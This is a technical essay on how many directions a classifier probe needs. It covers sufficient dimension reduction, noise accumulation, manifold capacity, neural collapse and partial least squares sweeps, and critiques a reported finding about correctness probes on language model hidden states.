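Sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of statistics, first projects the data linearly onto a subspace and then allows any classifier. The goal is to find the smallest subspace that keeps all the information the data contain about the label. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) traces the field to a 1991 paper by Ker-Chau Li and to later work by R. Dennis Cook.

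A subspace is sufficient if a hidden state's projection onto it contains all the information the hidden state has about the label. Boonstra, Kim and Young (2025), in *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, list two equivalent conditions. Either the label has the same probabilities given the projection as given the full hidden state, or hidden states with the same projection have the same distribution in every class. The full space always meets these conditions, as *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) points out, so the quantity of interest is the dimension of the smallest sufficient subspace. This dimension is 0 if the label is independent of the hidden state.

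For the shifted clouds, the dimension is 1. The logarithm of each class's Gaussian likelihood contains the squared distance from the hidden state to that class's centre. Subtracting one class's log-likelihood from the other's cancels the squares and leaves 2s, where s is the hidden state's position along the line between the centres, measured from the midpoint. The other 999 directions do not affect the result. Chen, Wu and colleagues (*Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification*, 2018) prove that one direction is enough for any two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and Boonstra and colleagues give a limit of K − 1 directions for K such classes.

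If the classes share a spread that isn't round, the single direction that best separates them usually differs from the line between their centres. Suppose two coordinates contain nearly the same noise, but only the first differs between classes on average. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes most of the noise, so the best direction includes the second coordinate even though its average is the same in both classes.

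The nested clouds need all 1,000 directions. Because the two classes have different spreads, the squares no longer cancel, and the comparison depends on the sum of the squares of all the coordinates. Leaving out any direction removes part of that sum. *Quadratic Discriminant Analysis by Projection* (2021) notes that in symmetric cases like this, all directions are equally good when used alone. Here the best classifier that uses one direction has an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance, while using all 1,000 gives an AUC of 0.999.

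If the clouds differed in spread along only seven directions, the smallest sufficient subspace would have seven dimensions. With more or fewer such directions, the smallest sufficient subspace for a two-class label can have any dimension up to the ambient dimension. For Gaussian classes in general, Boonstra and colleagues show that the subspace combines directions due to differences in the means with those due to differences in the covariances.

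For a two-class label, the readout dimension, the number of independent class probabilities and the bottleneck dimension can't exceed 1, whatever the data look like. Reporting that a linear probe for correctness depends on a single direction therefore only restates the definition of a two-class linear probe. Finding that the smallest sufficient subspace for correctness has three dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional hidden state would be a discovery, because the data could have required hundreds.

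The estimation method can still determine the answer in advance. Li's original technique, sliced inverse regression, rescales the hidden states to have equal variance in every direction, averages them within each class, and applies PCA to the averages. With two classes there are only two averages, so, as Chen and colleagues warn, it can return only one direction. In the nested clouds the true averages coincide, so that direction would reflect only sampling noise. Wang and Wang's method allows each class its own covariance, but it also builds its directions from differences between class means and would find nothing real in the nested clouds. Methods that compare class covariances, such as sliced average variance estimation, which Cook and Sanford Weisberg proposed in 1991, can find the directions that distinguish these clouds.

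The dimension also depends on whether we want to keep all the information about the label or just the best guess. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state determines whether an answer is more likely to be correct or incorrect, and the second determines whether we can be 60 or 90 percent sure. The best guess depends only on the first coordinate, but the class probabilities depend on both, so a probe that uses both will have a higher AUC. Boonstra and colleagues describe the subspace needed for the best guess, called the central discriminant subspace, which can be smaller than the sufficient subspace. The two are the same when the classes are Gaussian.

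### Sufficient subspaces and intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension can be larger or smaller than the dimension of the smallest sufficient subspace. The intrinsic dimension is 1,000 for the shifted clouds and 1 for the uneven circle, while the smallest sufficient subspace has dimension 1 for the clouds and 2 for the circle.

One direction isn't enough for the uneven circle. When the circle is projected onto a line through its centre, every position except the two ends comes from two points of the circle, which are mirror images across the line. One direction is therefore enough only if mirror images always have the same label. In the uneven circle, the two arcs of each class have different lengths, so a reflection that preserves the labels would have to map each of the four arcs onto itself. The mirror line would then pass through the midpoints of all four arcs, but a line crosses a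 circle at no more than two points.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | Readout, class probabilities and bottleneck | Smallest sufficient subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted clouds | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested clouds | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Quartered circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uneven circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the quartered circle, a classifier that uses only x + y can always get the label right, even though the label depends on whether x and y have the same sign. On a circle of radius 1, (x + y)² = 1 + 2xy, so x and y have the same sign exactly when x + y is above 1 or below −1. A linear probe on x + y can set only one threshold, so it can separate only one of the two same-sign quadrants from the rest. Its accuracy is at most 75 percent, and its AUC is still 0.5.

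The difference x − y works equally well, so the quartered circle has two smallest sufficient subspaces, which share only the zero point. The standard theory defines the central subspace as the intersection of all sufficient subspaces, but here that intersection contains no information about the label. Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels (2025), in *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models*, explain that the central subspace then doesn't exist. It always exists if the data fill a convex region, one without holes or dents. If the points filled the whole disc, for instance, the quadrant label would need both coordinates and the central subspace would be the plane.

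*Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction for compositional data* (2025) proves that the same failure occurs for proportions that add up to 1, such as the shares of minerals in a rock. We can leave out any one proportion because the others determine it, so no proportion belongs to every sufficient subspace. Hidden states with a low intrinsic dimension also lie on or near a thin set within a much larger space. Such data may have many sufficient subspaces, even if the dimension of the sufficient subspace is well defined.

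If the hidden states form a thin set, this also puts a loose upper limit on the number of directions the task needs. When the states lie exactly on a smooth surface of d dimensions, almost any projection onto 2d + 1 directions keeps all the points distinct, a result closely related to Hassler Whitney's 1936 embedding theorem. So 2d + 1 directions are always sufficient, which would be 17 to 25 directions for an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12. But the guarantee no longer holds if the states scatter even slightly off the surface. The projection may also bring points with different labels so close together that no classifier could learn to separate them from a realistic number of examples.

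The strict definition is not useful for a finite collection of hidden states, because almost any single direction gives each state a different value. One direction is therefore formally sufficient for any label, even one assigned by coin toss.

A practical measurement therefore needs held-out data and a tolerance. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) look for the smallest linear projection after which a neural-network probe loses at most 0.05 in accuracy compared with one trained on the full hidden state. The tolerance can change the measured dimension a great deal. In the nested clouds, about 300 of the 1,000 directions are enough to bring the AUC within 0.05 of its maximum, although each of the other 700 carries as much information as any of the 300.

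## Why many-dimensional data can be separated along few directions

A classifier may use far fewer directions than the data span. The usual explanation is that a hidden state serves many purposes at once, so most of its variation has nothing to do with any one label, and a label with only a few values can show up as a shift in the average hidden state. For two classes, such a shift is always a single direction, but the other parts of the explanation do not always hold.

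### The argument and its weak points

The first step is sound for language models. A model uses the hidden state at each token to predict the next token, and later tokens draw on the same state, so the state has to reflect anything that affects how the text continues. The step is weaker for a network trained on a single classification task, because the network can discard whatever the task doesn't need.

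The shifted clouds from the previous section illustrate the second step. Each of their 1,000 directions contributes a variance of 1, and the distance between the centres adds 1 to the total. The label accounts for 0.1 percent of the total variance, yet a probe along the right direction has an AUC of 0.92. But some labels depend on most of the variation. If unusual texts scattered more widely than ordinary ones in every direction, they would be like the wider of the nested clouds, and a classifier would need hundreds of directions to identify them.

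A label can show up as a mean shift, as in the third step, but it doesn't have to. One reason to expect a mean shift is that layers largely compute weighted sums of coordinates, so later layers can easily use one. Correctness seems to fit this pattern, since Cho and colleagues classified answers about as well by their distance to the two class means as with a trained probe. But two classes can have the same mean and differ only in spread, as the nested clouds do. Each class can also consist of several clusters, or the boundary between the classes can be curved.

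For an example with several clusters, suppose correct and incorrect answers about medicine lie 2 units apart along one direction, those about law lie 2 units apart along a perpendicular direction, and so on for ten subjects, with a variance of 1 in every direction. A probe trained on one subject has an AUC of 0.92 within it. The best single probe for all ten subjects uses an equal mixture of the ten directions, and its AUC is only 0.67. Although the label has two values, separating them as well as possible across all the subjects takes ten directions, plus any that reveal the subject.

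No linear probe could perfectly separate the two circles in the previous section, because they need a curved boundary. Similarly, if a network places the twelve months evenly around a circle, one direction is enough to separate April to September from the rest of the year, but no straight line can separate the months with 31 days from the shorter ones.

The fourth step is true by definition, even when the direction mixes many coordinates. A shift of 0.063 in each of 1,000 coordinates is also a shift of 2 units along a single direction.

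### The cost of finding the direction

A probe has to learn its direction from labelled examples, which gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the shifted clouds again have a variance of 1 in every direction and means 2 apart, but now in D dimensions.

If we know the direction between the means, we can score each hidden state by its position along that direction. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the class averages are 2 apart. If we subtract the score of a random negative example from that of a random positive one, the difference has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The calculation does not involve the number of dimensions, D, so the AUC is the same in 10 dimensions as in 1,000.

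Now suppose we estimate the direction by averaging n examples of each class and subtracting one average from the other. Each average has an error with variance 1/n in every direction, so their difference has an error with variance 2/n. Over D directions, the error has a squared length of about 2D/n. It is nearly at right angles to the true difference, which has a squared length of 4, so the estimated difference has a squared length of about 4 + 2D/n. Along this estimated direction, the class means are only 4/√(4 + 2D/n) apart, while the standard deviation within each class is still 1. Dividing by √2 as before gives

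AUC ≈ Φ(4 ÷ √(8 + 4D/n))

| Dimensions | Examples per class | Squared length of the error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Direction known | 0 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.88 |

With 1,000 dimensions and 100 examples per class, the estimated difference between the class means is typically off by 0.14 along any one direction. Together these errors have a length of about 4.5, more than twice the true distance between the means, so the estimated direction is 66 degrees off. Discarding 990 of the 999 useless directions in advance would return the AUC to 0.92, but working out which ones to discard also takes labels.

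Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, prove the corresponding result for accuracy, which falls from 84 percent with a known direction to 66 percent in the third row. They also calculate the effect of estimating the covariance between coordinates, as Fisher's method does. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples per class, this would lower the AUC from 0.88 to 0.79. The simpler probe does better here because the coordinates are uncorrelated.

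Statisticians call this effect noise accumulation. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows it in a simulation with 1,000 features and a sample size of 100, where features beyond the tenth contain no signal. The classes separated well with 2 features and fairly well with 40, but with 200 the accumulated noise outweighed the signal.

### Why more dimensions can help with few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested whether the hidden states of ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object, could distinguish 1,000 other kinds absent from its training data. For a pair such as coatis and numbats, they averaged the hidden states of a few images of each animal and assigned every new image to the nearer average. This is the same rule as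 in the Gaussian example, with the threshold halfway between the two averages. Accuracy averaged 98.6 percent with five training images of each kind and 92 percent with one.

Their theory predicts the error on each class from a signal-to-noise ratio. For test examples from class 1, with m training examples per class, its main terms are

SNR = ½ × [‖Δx₀‖² + (R₂²/R₁² − 1)/m] ÷ √[1/(D₁m) + ‖Δx₀·U₂‖²/m + ‖Δx₀·U₁‖²]

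| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R₁², R₂² | The total variance of each class |
| Δx₀ | The vector between the class centres, divided by R₁ |
| ‖Δx₀‖² | Signal: the squared distance between the centres, relative to the variance of class 1 |
| R₂²/R₁² − 1 | Bias: how much more class 2 varies than class 1 |
| D₁ | Dimension: the participation ratio of class 1 |
| ‖Δx₀·U₁‖², ‖Δx₀·U₂‖² | Signal–noise overlap: how much each class varies along the line between the centres |

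The paper's main text defines R² as an average over all axes, but D₁ equals the participation ratio only if R² is the total variance. The error rate is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the SNR, so it is 50 percent at an SNR of 0, 16 percent at 1, and 2 percent at 2.

The bias term arises because the average of a few widely scattered examples tends to lie far from the true centre of their class. New examples of the more varied class then look too far from their own class's average. Sorscher and colleagues found that, with one training image of each flower, the rule recognised 87 percent of prairie gentian images but only 44 percent of plumbago images.

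More training examples shrink every term that contains m, leaving only the signal and the overlap for class 1. That overlap limits accuracy, even when a linear classifier that accounts for the spread of the classes could separate them perfectly.

The dimension term reflects chance alignment between the way a test image differs from its class centre and the ways the training images differ from theirs. When these differences line up, the test image can end up closer to the wrong class average. Spreading a fixed amount of variance over more directions makes two random differences more nearly perpendicular, so chance alignment matters less. It also leaves less of the variance along the line between the centres.

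For example, suppose two classes have centres 2 apart and each has a total variance of 10, spread evenly over the same directions. With five training examples per class, the rule is right about 75 percent of the time in 10 dimensions and 98 percent in 100.

In the Gaussian example, the noise grew with the dimension because each added dimension had a variance of 1. The total variance reached 1,000 in 1,000 dimensions, while the centres stayed 2 apart. One of Wang and Jiang's formulas covers both cases. The noise due to estimating the averages is proportional to S/n, where S is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. If D directions each have a variance of 1, S is D, so the noise grows with the dimension. If a fixed total variance V is split evenly among them, S is V²/D, so the noise shrinks as D increases.

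The two calculations agree in detail only if we add noise–noise overlap, a term that Sorscher and colleagues' short formula omits. This term measures how much the two classes vary in the same directions. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) includes it. In the Gaussian example, the classes share all their directions, and the term is as large as the dimension term. Without it, the predicted accuracy with 1,000 dimensions and 100 examples per class would be 70 percent instead of 66.

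Giving a probe more directions from the same hidden state adds variance, as in the Gaussian example. Fixed total variance is a better model for comparing two layers or networks whose classes have similar overall spread. Even then, other properties may change along with the dimension. St-Yves and colleagues found that in human brain scans and in image networks, dimension tended to fall as the relative distance between class centres rose.

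*A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019) hypothesised that the best representations for learning from very few examples would have fewer intrinsic dimensions. It relied on a general upper bound on how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training examples. The bound loosens as dimensions are added, but it doesn't depend on how much variance each one has. It is therefore the same whether the added dimensions spread the same total variance more thinly or increase the total.

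### How many classes fit

Manifold capacity measures how many classes a representation can keep apart at once. Here, a manifold is the cloud of hidden states belonging to one class. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, consider P clouds in N dimensions and randomly label each cloud positive or negative. A linear classifier succeeds if it puts every point of every cloud on the correct side. The capacity is the largest ratio of P to N at which some linear classifier almost always succeeds.

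For single points, the capacity is 2, so a linear classifier in 1,000 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of up to about 2,000 points. The opposite extreme is a flat cloud that extends without limit in D directions. The classifier's direction must be at right angles to all D directions of every cloud. With P clouds in N dimensions, this leaves N − DP dimensions, in which each cloud acts as a single point. Setting P equal to 2(N − DP) gives a capacity, P/N, of 2/(1 + 2D). When D is 10, the limit in 1,000 dimensions is only about 95 clouds.

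Real clouds lie between these extremes. If they have many dimensions and are not too small, then

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) ÷ D

where R is the effective radius of a cloud, relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is its effective dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, about 20 clouds fit if R is 1 and D is 100. Halving the radius raises the number to 50, while halving the dimension raises it to 40.

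High capacity does not mean that a label needs few well-chosen directions. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) explain capacity in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* in terms of the smallest random subspace in which the classes remain separable, averaged over random labellings. Random directions separate classes much less efficiently than chosen ones. Projecting the shifted clouds onto 250 random directions out of 1,000 halves the distance between their centres but leaves the spread along each direction unchanged. The best probe in that subspace then has an AUC of only 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the single direction between the centres.

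The effective dimension also differs from the intrinsic dimension because it depends on the points that determine where the separating plane can go. The direction of the best plane is a weighted sum of one point from each cloud's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the cloud. These points, called anchor points, move when the positions or labels of the other clouds change. The effective radius is the typical distance of a cloud's anchor points from its centre.

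Chung and colleagues define a cloud's effective dimension using a vector t of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, which represents the influence of the other clouds. They take the dot product of t and the unit vector from the cloud's centre towards the anchor point, square it, and average over many choices of t. For a round ball, the anchor point always lies along the same line as t, so the average equals the full number of dimensions. If a cloud is much longer in some directions than in others, the anchor points lie mostly along the long directions, and the average can be much lower.

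Chung and colleagues applied the theory to winding curves like the one described earlier, with an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear span dimension of 100. The effective dimension of such a curve is roughly 2 log 100, or about 9, when the curve is small relative to its distance from the origin. If we enlarge the curve without changing its shape, the effective dimension rises towards 100. Similarly, the hidden states for one class of photographs in the image network GoogLeNet spanned 1,023 directions but had an effective dimension of about 15 when scaled to a small size.

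In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) point out that a higher dimension lowers capacity but helps with learning from few examples. The theories of capacity and few-example learning treat extreme points differently. A ball of radius R extends a distance R from its centre in every direction, but in D dimensions a typical point lies only about R/√D from the centre along any given direction. A classifier that must keep the whole ball on one side has to allow for the ball's full extent, and each added dimension is another direction to avoid. The error rate in few-example learning depends on typical points, which lie closer to the centre along the relevant direction as D grows.

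Li and colleagues report that in ResNet image classifiers, capacity rises from layer to layer as the effective radius and dimension fall. Chou and colleagues varied how much training changed a network's internal features, as opposed to only its final readout. Accuracy improved at both ends of this range, but capacity increased more in networks whose features changed more.

Similar work on language models is at an early stage. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) groups sentences with the same class label into clouds and uses capacity to study how prompts affect the separation between them. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks capacity as a model reasons. *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (2024) extends the theory beyond a single linear rule by letting the rule change with the context, which would suit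 the ten-subject example.

### When training removes the other variation

The gap can close if a network learns only one classification task. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes image classifiers that continue training after they stop making errors on their training examples. In the last hidden layer, the states of each class converge on the class mean, so the variation within classes almost disappears. The class means, measured from their overall average, become equal in length and separated by equal angles. Two class means end up at opposite ends of a line, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

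K classes arranged like this span exactly K − 1 dimensions. The hidden states of a ten-class network would therefore end up varying in 9 directions, however many coordinates the layer has, and all 9 would separate classes. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) notes that neural collapse is defined on the training data, so the hidden states of new examples can still vary within a class.

Language models do not meet the usual conditions for neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists several, including that very similar hidden states should belong to the same class and that training should continue past zero error. Neither condition can hold when the classes are possible next tokens, because the same text can have many valid continuations. There are also too many classes. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and placing that many class means at equal angles would take almost 50,000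 dimensions, but its smallest version has 768. Correctness is also not one of the classes that a language model learns to predict, so neural collapse can't explain why a probe for correctness needs so few directions.

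## What a sweep over PLS components measures

Subtracting one class mean from the other gives a quick probe, but it ignores that some directions are noisier than others. Partial least squares (PLS) starts from the same difference and corrects it by adding one component at a time. A sweep tries 1, 2, 3 and more components and scores each version on held-out data. The 2 to 8 that Cho and colleagues reported is the number of components that scored highest in their sweeps. This number depends on the noise in the hidden states and on how many labels are available.

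### How PLS builds its components

Herman Wold developed PLS in the 1960s for economics, and chemists later made it popular. A chemist may have only 70 samples but measure how each absorbs light at 700 wavelengths, with neighbouring wavelengths giving almost the same reading. Hidden states pose a similar problem because they have hundreds or thousands of correlated coordinates and few labels.

For a two-class label, we code the classes as +1 and −1 and proceed as follows.

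1. Centre the data by subtracting the average hidden state from every hidden state and the average label from every label.
2. Compute the covariance of each coordinate with the label. Scale this list of covariances to length 1 and use it as the direction.
3. Give each example a score, which is its position along that direction.
4. Predict every coordinate from the score by simple regression, and subtract the prediction. The coordinates that remain have no covariance with the score.
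5. Return to step 2 with what remains.

After k rounds, we predict the label from the k scores by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error.

The direction in step 2 is the one whose scores have the greatest covariance with the label. In the first round, this is the direction between the class means, because the list of covariances equals 2π(1 − π) times the difference between the means, where π is the share of examples that are positive.

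PLS maximises the covariance between the score and the label. The squared covariance is the squared correlation multiplied by the variances of the score and the label (del Val, Berrendero and Suárez, 2023, *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution*), so a noisy direction can rank highly just because its scores vary a lot. If PLS maximised correlation instead, its first direction would already be the best that least squares can find, and there would be no reason to sweep over the number of components.

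### A worked example in ten dimensions

Suppose hidden states have ten coordinates, and there are two equally common Gaussian classes whose means differ by 2 in each of the first two coordinates. The variance within each class is 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in each of the others. The last eight coordinates contain no information about the label and get a weight of 0 throughout, so we can leave them out of the arithmetic.

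The two coordinates' covariances with the label are (1, 1), half the difference between the class means, so the first component weights the coordinates equally. Along this direction the class means are 2.83 apart, and the standard deviation within each class is √5, or 2.24. The AUC is Φ(2.83 ÷ (2.24 × √2)), or 0.81.

Equal weights are a poor choice because the first coordinate is three times as noisy as the second. PLS accounts for this in step 4. The first coordinate dominates the score, so the regression predicts a rise of 1.11 in the first coordinate for each unit of score, but only 0.30 in the second. Subtracting these predictions changes the covariances with the label from (1, 1) to (−0.57, 0.57). The second direction therefore shifts weight from the first coordinate to the second.

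| Components | Covariance with the label before this step | Weights of the resulting classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.14, 0.14) | 0.81 |
| 2 | (−0.57, 0.57) | (0.05, 0.47) | 0.93 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0.05, 0.47) | 0.93 |

With two components, the second coordinate has nine times the weight of the first. This is the best weighting for a linear classifier when the second coordinate has one ninth of the first's variance. A third component adds nothing because what remains has no covariance with the label.

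Like any two-class linear probe, the two-component classifier still depends on a single direction, (0.05, 0.47). A logistic regression trained on the k scores also depends on a single direction, because each score is a weighted sum of coordinates.

### Steps towards a single answer

The least-squares weights β solve Sβ = b, where S is the covariance matrix of the hidden states and b lists the covariance of each hidden-state coordinate with the label. In the example, the relevant part of S has rows (10, 1) and (1, 2). The variances are 10 and 2 because the gap between the class means adds 1 to each.

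Inge Helland showed in 1988 that PLS with k components gives the least-squares solution under one restriction. The weights must be a combination of

b, Sb, S²b, …, Sᵏ⁻¹b

The set of all such combinations is a Krylov subspace. In the example, b is (1, 1) and Sb is (11, 3). With one component, the weights must be a multiple of (1, 1). With two components, they are (12b − Sb)/19, or (1/19, 9/19), as in the table.

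Krylov subspaces also appear in the conjugate gradient method, a standard way, dating from 1952, to solve large systems of equations. The method starts with all weights at zero, computes the part of b that Sβ does not yet match, takes a step to reduce it, and repeats. Blazère, Loubes and Gamboa (2014), in *Partial Least Square*, credit Aloke Phatak and Frank de Hoog with showing that k steps of this method give the same weights as k PLS components. The number of components is therefore the number of steps taken towards one weight vector. In the example, the first step gives weights of (1/7, 1/7) and leaves a mismatch of (−0.57, 0.57), the same as the covariances that PLS finds at the start of its second round.

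The number of components PLS needs depends on the eigenvalues of S, which are the variances along the principal directions. Principal directions with the same variance span an eigenspace. Solving Sβ = b requires dividing the part of b in each eigenspace by its eigenvalue λ, but combinations of b, Sb and so on can only multiply that part by a polynomial in λ. A polynomial with k coefficients can equal 1/λ at k different values of λ, so with unlimited data PLS needs one component for each distinct eigenvalue whose eigenspace contains a nonzero part of b. In the example, S has eigenvalues of 10.12, 1.88 and 1, with 1 occurring eight times. Since b has a nonzero part in only the first two eigenspaces, two components are enough.

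If the classes have the same covariance, there is a simpler way to count. PLS needs one component for each distinct noise level, or within-class variance, among the principal directions of the noise along which the class means differ. The example has two such levels, 9 and 1. This count says little about how many coordinates contain a signal:

- If the classes differed by 2 in all ten coordinates, PLS would still need two components.
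- If they differed in 1,000 coordinates with equal, uncorrelated noise, PLS would need one.
- If they differed in one coordinate, PLS could need many.

Rotating the first two axes of the example by 45 degrees shows how the last case can arise. The classes now differ only in the first coordinate, by 2.83. Both coordinates have a within-class variance of 5, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. PLS starts with the first coordinate alone and gets an AUC of 0.81. Its second component subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate, which cancels much of the shared noise and raises the AUC to 0.93. This component adds no separate signal, because the class averages are the same in the second coordinate.

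Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, give an even simpler case. Two variables have variance 1 and covariance ½, and the outcome is the first variable plus independent noise. The outcome depends on one direction, yet PLS needs two components to find it. They also ran a simulation with 4,000 cases and 300-dimensional word vectors. The outcome was a weighted sum of three directions, so it again depended on just one. The PLS weights matched those of slightly stabilised least squares with an agreement of only about 0.69 for one component and at least 0.98 for ten, where 1 is a perfect match. The later components improved the predictions without revealing any new direction related to the outcome.

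Rescaling the data can also change the number of components needed. Analysts often standardise each coordinate to a variance of 1 before running PLS, as Cho and colleagues did. In the original ten-dimensional example, standardising lets a single component reach an AUC of 0.93 because it shrinks the noisy coordinate. In the rotated version, standardising doesn't help, and one component still gets 0.81. Both versions contain the same information, and without standardising, PLS performs the same on both. Since the axes of a hidden state aren't special, a count that depends on them is hard to interpret as a property of the model.

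Real data rarely have only a few distinct eigenvalues. Even in the ten-dimensional example, the eight equal variances would differ slightly in any finite sample, and b would by chance have a nonzero projection onto all eight directions. PLS would then keep changing its weights up to the tenth component. But nearly equal eigenvalues behave almost like equal ones. Blazère and colleagues note that if the eigenvalues fall into k tight groups, k components are likely to fit the outcome well.

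### Why the curve rises and then falls

With unlimited data, adding components never worsens the least-squares fit. With limited data, PLS estimates every component from noisy covariances, so each one fits some of the noise. To show the effect, we can add 990 coordinates to the example, each with a variance of 1 and no difference between the classes. Standard approximations for large random matrices give these AUC values.

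| Examples per class | 1 component | 2 components | 3 components | All components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The middle row shows a familiar pattern for a sweep, with the AUC rising and then falling. The second component raises the AUC by correcting for the noisy coordinate. Later components fit only chance patterns in the sample, and the AUC falls back to its starting value.

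With 100 examples per class, the AUC peaks at one component. The second component contains a real correction, which would raise the AUC from 0.81 to 0.93 if we had enough labels. With so few, the second component's noise lowers the AUC slightly more than its correction raises it.

The AUC can fall when PLS adds a component that carries signal, as the top row of the table shows. This is a counterexample to Cho and colleagues' argument that if correctness were spread across many directions, adding dimensions would be "neutral at worst". They call the fall after the peak "the informative part" of their sweep, and explain it as a fixed supply of labels being used to fit noise. That explanation is sound, but a direction can contain both signal and noise, and with few labels the noise can outweigh the signal. Their probes had 640 to 1,280 training examples for hidden states of 768 or more numbers,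 so they were in the range where this can happen.

#### What a component costs

Statisticians measure the flexibility of a fit by its degrees of freedom. A slight change to one example's label moves the fitted value for that example by some fraction of the change. The degrees of freedom are the sum of these fractions over all examples. A regression on k predictors chosen in advance has k + 1 degrees of freedom, one for each weight and one for the constant.

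PLS also uses the labels to choose its directions, so a small change to a label changes both the directions and the weights. Krämer and Sugiyama (2011), in *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression*, showed how to estimate the total degrees of freedom. On three benchmark datasets, the total exceeded k + 1 for every number of components k. For ozone data with 12 predictors, one component used at least 4 degrees of freedom, and three used more than 10.

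Components cost more when the predictors are less correlated. Krämer and Sugiyama prove that if no principal direction accounts for more than half of the total variance, one component uses at least

1 + total variance ÷ largest variance along any direction

degrees of freedom. In the 1,000-dimensional example with 1,000 examples per class, this comes to more than 90. The number makes sense because the first component is a list of 1,000 covariances, all estimated from the labels. A classifier built from "two dimensions" is thus far more flexible than a regression on two predictors fixed in advance, and it can overfit much sooner than its component count suggests.

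#### Getting close and then moving away

Numerical analysts call this rise and fall semi-convergence. When the numbers in a system of equations contain errors, an iterative method such as conjugate gradient first approaches the true solution and then, if it continues, the exact solution of the wrong equations. With enough components, PLS reaches the ordinary least-squares fit, which is poor when there are about as many coordinates as examples.

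*Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (Lu, Goodhill and Hu, 2026) follows this path in simulations with 400 examples and about as many predictors. The prediction error of PLS was lowest at 2 to 5 components and then rose towards that of least squares.

Their own method searches the same Krylov subspace as PLS but combines b, Sb and so on differently. PLS minimises the error on the training examples, while the new method minimises the leave-one-out error, found by testing each example on a fit that excludes it. The new method's error rose by at most 20 percent as the subspace grew to 20 dimensions, and it was 5 to 16 percent lower than that of PLS even at the best component count for PLS. The extra directions did limited damage when the method weighted them carefully. Much of the fall in performance in a PLS sweep therefore comes from how PLS sets its weights, so the fall doesn't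 measure how much signal the extra directions contain.

### Adding labels to see whether the peak moves

We can distinguish the two explanations for an early peak by repeating the sweep with more and more training labels while keeping the model, the layer and the held-out examples fixed. If the peak moves to more components, the earlier peak reflected a shortage of labels. If it stays in the same place over a wide range of label counts, later components probably add little. In the table above, increasing the number of examples per class from 100 to 1,000 moves the peak from one component to two, and no further increase would move it beyond two.

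Theory gives reasons to expect the selected number of components to change with the data. In *Kernel Partial Least Squares is Universally Consistent*, Blanchard and Krämer (2018) prove that the predictions of a nonlinear form of PLS approach the best possible ones as data accumulate, provided that a suitable rule based on the data decides when to stop adding components. They also cite earlier results in which PLS with a fixed number of components failed to find the right weights when the number of dimensions grew with the number of examples.

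In simulations by Lu and colleagues, the best number of dimensions rose with the number of examples, although this was for their own method rather than PLS. In one setting, it was 2 with up to 500 examples and 6 with 2,000 or more. Adding a dimension brought the subspace closer to the ideal weights but also added an estimation error inversely proportional to the number of examples. More data therefore made it worthwhile to use more dimensions. The number of predictors also grew with the number of examples in these simulations, whereas it would stay fixed in a language model.

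The peak may move slowly, however. *Functional Partial Least-Squares* (Babii, Carrasco and Tsafack, 2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, the number of components a particular stopping rule selects in a variant of PLS grows no faster than roughly the eighth root of the number of labeled examples. Ten times as many examples would raise that limit by about a third, for example from 3 components to 4. If the variances along the principal directions fall off geometrically, the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. A sweep that tries only 8, 16 and 32 components could easily miss such a change, and so could a comparison between 500 and 1,000 labeled examples.

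We can also test components one at a time. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki fit PLS on half of the data and use the other half to check whether each component is correlated with what the earlier ones leave unexplained. They stop at the first component that fails. They tried several versions of the test on vectors for English words that people had rated for pleasantness. After the second component, the share of variance that PLS could predict on held-out words rose only from 0.601 to 0.625, so under common rules that favour small models, one would keep just two components. Yet the tests gave clear evidence for the third and fourth components, with p-values of about 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹¹, and all five components tested passed the simplest version. A component that passes improves on the earlier ones, but it isn't necessarily a separate cause or a new direction related to the outcome.

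### Other ways to correct for noise

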